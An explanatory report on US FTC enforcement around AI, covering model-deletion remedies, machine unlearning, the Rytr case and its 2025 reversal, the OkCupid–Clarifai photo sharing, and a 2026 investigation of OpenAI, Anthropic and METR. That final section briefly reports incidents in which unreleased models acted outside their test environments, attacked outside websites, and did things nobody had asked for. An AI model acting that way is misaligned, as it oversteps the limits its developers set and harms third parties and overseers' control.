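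The difference between deletion and retraining may be smaller in practice, because an order to delete a tainted model does not necessarily stop the company from training another on the 9.9 million lawful records. The company would then have to pay for a new training run and would lose whatever it could have earned in the meantime. That might put a small company out of business, even if a large one could easily absorb the loss.

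The options also differ in what the company can prove. Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that someone can find and remove a record in a training dataset, much as in a database. There is no clean way to do this with an example in a trained model, because training spreads each example's influence across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Cooper and colleagues describe retraining from scratch on a cleaned dataset as the "gold standard." A regulator could inspect that dataset and the training logs, provided the company had recorded where each record came from.

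Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it behaves more like one that was never trained on the records. It takes little computation, but a test that finds no trace of the records' influence does not prove that the influence is gone. In *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023), Achille, Kearns and colleagues, writing from Amazon's cloud business, say that besides solving the engineering problem, developers have to decide what "removing the effects" of data means and what kind of certificate would show it.

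One method Cooper and colleagues discuss divides the data among many smaller models and averages their outputs. If the hypothetical company had trained 100 sub-models on 100,000 records each, and all the unlawful records were in one group, it could drop that sub-model and keep the other 99. If the unlawful records were scattered at random, each group would contain about 1,000 of them and every sub-model would need retraining. Cooper and colleagues say such methods can give the same guarantee as full retraining, but typically only if the developer built the model that way from the start. These methods are therefore of little use to a regulator when the model has already been trained in the ordinary way.

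Deleting the whole model avoids these technical questions, but someone still has to find every copy. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Kogan and an affiliated company certified to Facebook that they had deleted the data. The Commission later found that other people or entities still had the data or models based on it.

### Is deleting the whole model proportionate?

Tiffany Li called the remedy "radical" in *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022). The most developed criticism is *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), by Georgetown law professor Wilf-Townsend. He accepts that deletion can stop continuing harm, such as a model disclosing private information, and that it spares regulators from putting a price on lost privacy. But he says the FTC has in effect applied a "no bad bytes" rule, under which any unlawful training data is enough to require deletion of the whole model. In Everalbum, for example, the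 order covered any facial recognition model developed with users' photos, regardless of how much the public datasets had contributed.

Wilf-Townsend would ask how much of a model's value comes from the unlawful data. Even if very little does, deletion might still be justified, depending on the company's culpability, the hardship to each side, and alternatives such as filtering or unlearning. Under this test, the company in the hypothetical would probably keep its model if the violation was an honest mistake, but might lose it if executives had knowingly broken the law.

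Kaminski objects that measuring the data's contribution would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion avoids. The objection is strong because the data's share of the records is a poor guide to its share of the value. In the Alexa case, the FTC noted that children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults', which made the recordings valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children. If the 1% in the hypothetical were the only children's voices in the dataset, removing them could ruin the model for children and barely affect other users.

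Christina Lee, another law professor, thinks the FTC has combined two remedies under one name, according to Kaminski's review. One is deleting a model because it was trained on unlawful data, which takes away a wrongful gain. The other, deleting a model because its use harms people, is closer to a product recall, which does not depend on whether the maker did anything wrong. The FTC blurred this distinction in the Rite Aid case by responding to a harmful use with a deletion order based on data.

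Lee also notes that many businesses may depend on one model. Deleting it can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong while having little effect on the company that broke the law, if that company is elsewhere in the supply chain. Recalls usually start with milder steps, such as warnings and repairs. In an August 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed comparable options for AI, including injunctions, fine-tuning and tracing a model's output back to its training data.

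These criticisms are more persuasive for a general-purpose model trained on billions of documents than for the products in the early FTC cases, where improperly obtained data was often central. Even so, the remedy's reputation for severity may limit its use. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that data and algorithm deletion "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

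### Could the FTC win a deletion order in court?

Calling these orders "disgorgement" creates a legal problem for the FTC, because disgorgement is usually a monetary remedy and *AMG* left the agency with injunctions but no monetary relief under Section 13(b). Wilf-Townsend argues that the name is wrong because deleting a model transfers no money and governs the company's future conduct, so a court could treat the order as an injunction. This is plausible, but a company could reply that destroying a valuable asset punishes past conduct, especially if the model itself harms nobody.

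When the Commission issues its own orders, it relies on its power to make companies stop unlawful practices. In the Cambridge Analytica opinion, it cited Supreme Court decisions that let it write orders broad enough to prevent similar violations. It described the deletion clause in one sentence and did not separately explain why that power extends to algorithms. The company was bankrupt and never responded to the complaint, so nobody pressed the Commission to explain.

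No contested FTC case has filled that gap. Everalbum agreed to its order, and the Kurbo and Alexa orders were settlements that federal courts approved. In 2022 Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy algorithms trained on unlawfully captured biometric data, but the parties' settlement did not require it. In September 2025 Kaminski wrote that model deletion had "only barely entered the picture" in litigation.

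Copyright law may produce a ruling first, because it expressly allows courts to order the destruction of articles used to make unlawful copies. In *Disgorgement & Destruction*, Roberts (2026) examines the New York Times's attempt to use this remedy against OpenAI. In *Ordering Model Deletion*, Wilf-Townsend (2024) argues that deletion in that case would probably be disproportionate and contrary to law.

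Regulators abroad have also endorsed or ordered the deletion of AI models. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy authorities, said in December 2024 that those authorities may in some circumstances order a company to erase an unlawfully developed model. The next month, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that rated how likely people were to have insufficient funds. Alipay had built it with data on about 40 million KakaoPay users, who had not properly consented to the transfer of their data.

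## How the FTC changed course after January 2025

Andrew Ferguson, one of the FTC's two Republican commissioners, replaced Lina Khan as chair in January 2025. Under Ferguson, the agency has taken a narrower view of when the maker of an AI tool breaks the law. It has settled prominent privacy cases without ordering anyone to delete data or models, and it has not advanced the commercial surveillance rule. It still pursues companies that break their promises, and since the summer of 2026 it has been investigating two leading AI developers.

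### Rytr's review generator

The clearest reversal concerns Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant with more than 40 tools for writing things such as emails, song lyrics and business pitches. One tool, launched in April 2021, wrote customer reviews. Users entered a product name or a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced up to three drafts. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited drafts. The FTC alleged that the drafts often contained specific details the user had not supplied, so a review posted as written would almost certainly be false.

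The commissioners voted 3-2 to bring the case against Rytr in September 2024, with Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voting no, according to the National Law Review. The FTC accused Rytr of deception for giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive other people, and of unfairness for offering a service meant to produce unlimited reviews quickly, whether or not they were true. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or advertised for that purpose.

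Rytr does not appear to have been one of Wiseman's cases. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists the Division of Advertising Practices, not his division, as the contact, and there is no evidence that he worked on the case.

### Is possible misuse enough?

The commissioners disagreed about whether a company breaks the law by selling a tool that its customers might misuse. The dispute concerned the "means and instrumentalities" theory, which goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing maker that falsely labeled garments as wool. The shops knew the labels were false but shoppers did not, and the Court held the maker responsible.

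Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the theory traditionally covers companies that supply something inherently deceptive or useful only for breaking the law, and companies that supply misleading sales material that someone else passes on to consumers. Rytr had made no false statement, and an honest customer could use its tool to draft an honest review. For a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, Ferguson would require proof that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer would use it to break the law. Otherwise, he said, the theory would cover makers of pencils, printers and word processors.

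Ferguson's best evidence was the FTC's own rulemaking. Earlier in 2024, the agency had dropped a "means and instrumentalities" provision from its rule against impersonating businesses and government because commenters warned that it would punish suppliers who knew nothing about the fraud. The agency then proposed a new version with a knowledge requirement. He also objected on free speech grounds because the FTC was holding a company liable for a product that helps people write.

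The unfairness charge does not depend on knowledge in the same way, so Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, disputed the FTC's treatment of injury and benefits. She argued that the FTC had not identified any Rytr review that anyone had posted, and that it had given no weight to the time the tool saved or to the chance that a draft might remind an honest customer of something worth mentioning. She thought the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject, because other companies change their behavior in response.

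The nonprofit Consumer Reports (2024) defended the case in a comment to the agency. It cited nearly a hundred data security cases since 2005 in which the FTC had held companies responsible for failing to anticipate attackers. It also cited Qchex, a service that let customers create checks on any bank account without adequately verifying that they controlled it. The FTC sued successfully, even though fraudsters had written the bad checks. Consumer Reports said this was not strict liability, because the unfairness test requires only precautions whose benefits outweigh their costs. It argued that a company should do more if its design makes misuse likely. Rytr's form had few fields for facts about the product, and the company set no limit on the number of reviews.

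The usage figures partly support this reply. The FTC alleged that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. Holyoak objected that the agency generally did not say over what period. But the tool was only about three and a half years old, so 10,000 reviews would average at least eight a day. Even someone who asked for three versions of each review would have been reviewing nearly three products a day. One subscriber produced reviews for garage door repair companies across the country, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*.

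The FTC also counted 630 subscribers with more than 100 reviews each. That could mean as few as one review every twelve days, a rate an enthusiastic shopper might reach. The figures therefore support limiting bulk use more than they support banning the product.

Ferguson's pencil comparison is weak because a pencil doesn't invent details about a product, and its maker has no record of what people write, while Rytr had usage records. Ferguson accepted that a supplier with reason to know about fraud can be liable, so he would have found it harder to dismiss a complaint that focused on those records and how Rytr's managers interpreted them.

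### The Commission sets the order aside

In America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the White House instructed the FTC to review investigations begun under the Biden administration for theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation," according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. It also instructed the FTC to review all final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden.

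On December 22, 2025, the FTC canceled the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only commissioners listed on the decision, voted 2-0. In the *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they largely adopted the two dissents, concluding that the 2024 complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that the Rytr order therefore protected nobody and burdened innovation. Mufarrige, the consumer protection bureau's director, said that condemning a technology for its potential misuse was "inconsistent with the law and ordered liberty."

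Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the order. The direct effect on the company may be small, since it had stopped offering the review tool by September 2024. Ben Winters, who had welcomed the Rite Aid action while at EPIC, had since moved to the Consumer Federation of America. In its *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), he said the decision "puts tech company profits over people."

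The decision leaves AI subject to Section 5. The commissioners said they would still act against companies that use AI to break the law or that exaggerate what their AI can do. They cited the FTC's order against DoNotPay, which was accused of deceiving consumers about its AI service. Ferguson had supported that case on the same day he dissented in Rytr.

The reasoning also barely weakens the Rite Aid case, because Rite Aid used the facial recognition system itself and the FTC described real customers whom Rite Aid's staff had searched or thrown out. Unless courts accept Wiseman's view that the loss of privacy is itself an injury, cases against location data brokers are harder to reconcile with the decision, because the buyer, not the broker, would do any stalking.

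### OkCupid, Clarifai and deletion without an order

The OkCupid settlement shows a similar retreat on remedies. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler, founder of the facial recognition company Clarifai, wrote to one of OkCupid's founders that the dating site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data." OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. The site gave Clarifai nearly three million user photos, along with location and demographic data, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). OkCupid had no formal agreement with Clarifai and did not restrict how it could use the material. OkCupid's privacy policy ruled out this kind of sharing, and the site did not tell users or let them opt out. Clarifai trained facial recognition models on the photos.

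The FTC began investigating after a 2019 New York Times article and announced a settlement on March 30, 2026. OkCupid and its parent, Match Group, agreed to a 20-year ban on misrepresenting their data practices. They paid nothing and did not have to delete anything or set up a compliance program. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

The same day, Meador called deletion one of "the more extreme measures." He added, according to Hughes and Whitford, that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy has to solve the problem. The OkCupid settlement does not meet that standard very well, because OkCupid's promise to describe its practices honestly did nothing about the photos and models that Clarifai already had. The FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney also required no deletion. These are only two settlements, but they fit Meador's description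 of deletion as an extreme measure.

Clarifai then deleted the material anyway and certified the deletion to the FTC on April 7, eight days after the settlement. On April 16 it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data and had not shared the data with third parties. Trahan called this "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should not have settled for less.

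The episode shows that a company may give up contested data and models without an order against it. It is weaker evidence that the FTC does not need such orders. Clarifai had the photos for about twelve years and did not say how long it used the models. If it had already replaced the models with better ones, it lost very little by deleting them. A company in a similar position might reasonably conclude that it could use the data for years and delete it once the case became public, which is the incentive that algorithmic disgorgement is supposed to remove.

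The OkCupid settlement also does not require Clarifai to keep its word about the deletion, because Clarifai was not a party to the case. Its certification still has some weight, since knowingly lying to a federal agency can be a crime. The FTC could have sought a partial solution from the Rite Aid order, which required the company to tell third parties to delete what it had sent them. The same duty for OkCupid would not have bound Clarifai directly.

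### Back to promises and consent

OkCupid was still a case about broken promises, the area where the new leadership has been most consistent with the old. In September 2025, Mufarrige described the basic principles of consumer protection as helping people make informed choices and making companies keep their promises, according to GALA's *FTC Bureau of Consumer Protection Director on Privacy Rules and AI Regulation*. Ferguson told the House that the FTC brings privacy cases where companies have misrepresented their data practices or where those practices have caused substantial injury (Mondaq's *Privacy, AI and Consumer Protection Takeaways From FTC Chairman's House Testimony*). Both statements fit Wiseman's 2024 advice to say what you do and do what you say.

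The change concerns what the FTC should require of companies beyond honesty. At the agency's February 2026 workshop, Mufarrige took almost the opposite position from the one Wiseman had argued in 2024. He said the FTC's privacy work should support consumer choice within a notice and consent framework. He called earlier efforts to add substantive limits on collecting and using data misguided, according to Wiley Connect's *FTC Examines Consumer Injuries and Benefits in the Data-Driven Economy*.

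The agency has also withdrawn much of the informal guidance it issued on its business blog under Khan, according to *Update on the FTC's Privacy Program Under Trump/Ferguson* (Freeman and Bowling, 2025). Wiseman had defended such posts in 2024. Meador said in March 2026 that the Commission would issue its own guidance and that he did not want to regulate privacy through settlements.

Substantive limits remain where a more specific law supports them. The FTC's amended children's privacy rule limits how long companies may retain children's data and requires separate parental consent before they share it with third parties for targeted advertising. These duties apply regardless of what a company promises in its privacy policy.

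### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR

On September 30, 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). The confirmation followed several security incidents in which unreleased models had acted outside their test environments or attacked outside websites. But the FTC started investigating before the best-known OpenAI incident, so that incident cannot have been the original reason.

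On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena it can use before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Curi's source said the agency also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organizations later. METR may be one of those organizations, but it is unclear whether the FTC suspects it of anything or mainly wants its records.

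An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to the two companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). As of early December, there was no sign that the agency had filed a complaint or settled. It is unclear which FTC division is running the investigation, so there is no basis for attributing it to Wiseman.

The investigation is a notable change for Ferguson, who wrote in the Rytr dissent that the FTC's "aggressive move into AI regulation is premature." In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan links the change to the security incidents of summer 2026, after which the administration began stressing that existing laws cover AI. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's new AI task force, so the FTC's work is now closely connected to White House policy.

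### Two officials, one principle

At a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, Ferguson gave his fullest account of the law on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. He said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should enforce existing ones. He also said businesses that use agents remain responsible when something goes wrong (PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026)). When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" He objected to describing agents as if they were people, saying this helps companies avoid blame.

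Wiseman had used the same image two years earlier, when he told the advertising summit that AI is a new tool but the old rules still apply. Ferguson agreed at the time, writing in his Rytr dissent that same month that the law should punish people who lie and steal with AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment." So the principle did not change with the leadership, though Wiseman applied it to a retailer that had deployed a faulty system without safeguards and Ferguson applied it to a supplier whose customers might commit fraud.

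The new investigation is consistent with the Rytr decision, because a laboratory that loses control of its own model during a test cannot blame an independent customer. Ferguson's tool example is less helpful here because it covers an agent that follows someone's instructions, while the more worrying incidents involve models that did things nobody had asked for.

To hold a company liable for those under the unfairness test, the FTC would probably have to argue that the company failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger. The agency used that theory against Rite Aid, and Consumer Reports defended it in Rytr. The FTC would also need evidence of substantial injury to consumers, which may be hard to find if the main victim was another technology company.

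A deception case might be simpler. If a developer advertised safeguards it did not have, the FTC could treat this like any other false claim. The agency has requested marketing materials, which suggests that it is considering such a case. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in September 2026.

### Wiseman's public remarks since January 2025

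Wiseman has said little in public about these changes. The IAPP lists him as a speaker on the panel "Anatomy of an Investigation" at its 2025 Global Privacy Summit, but no account of his remarks has been found.

Wiseman's main reported remarks come from an online IAPP meeting on January 21, 2026, a month after the Rytr decision. According to IAPP's *FTC shares insight into its children's privacy priorities*, he discussed the amended children's privacy rule, age verification and the Take It Down Act. That law requires platforms to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, posted without the subject's consent. Wiseman said his division would help enforce it and would be ready "on day one."

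He did not discuss Rytr or model deletion in the reported remarks, and the investigation of the AI companies had not yet begun. He advised companies to watch new complaints and orders because they "signal the commissioners' priorities at the time." This is ordinary advice from a staff official who carries out those priorities, and it does not show whether he agrees with them.
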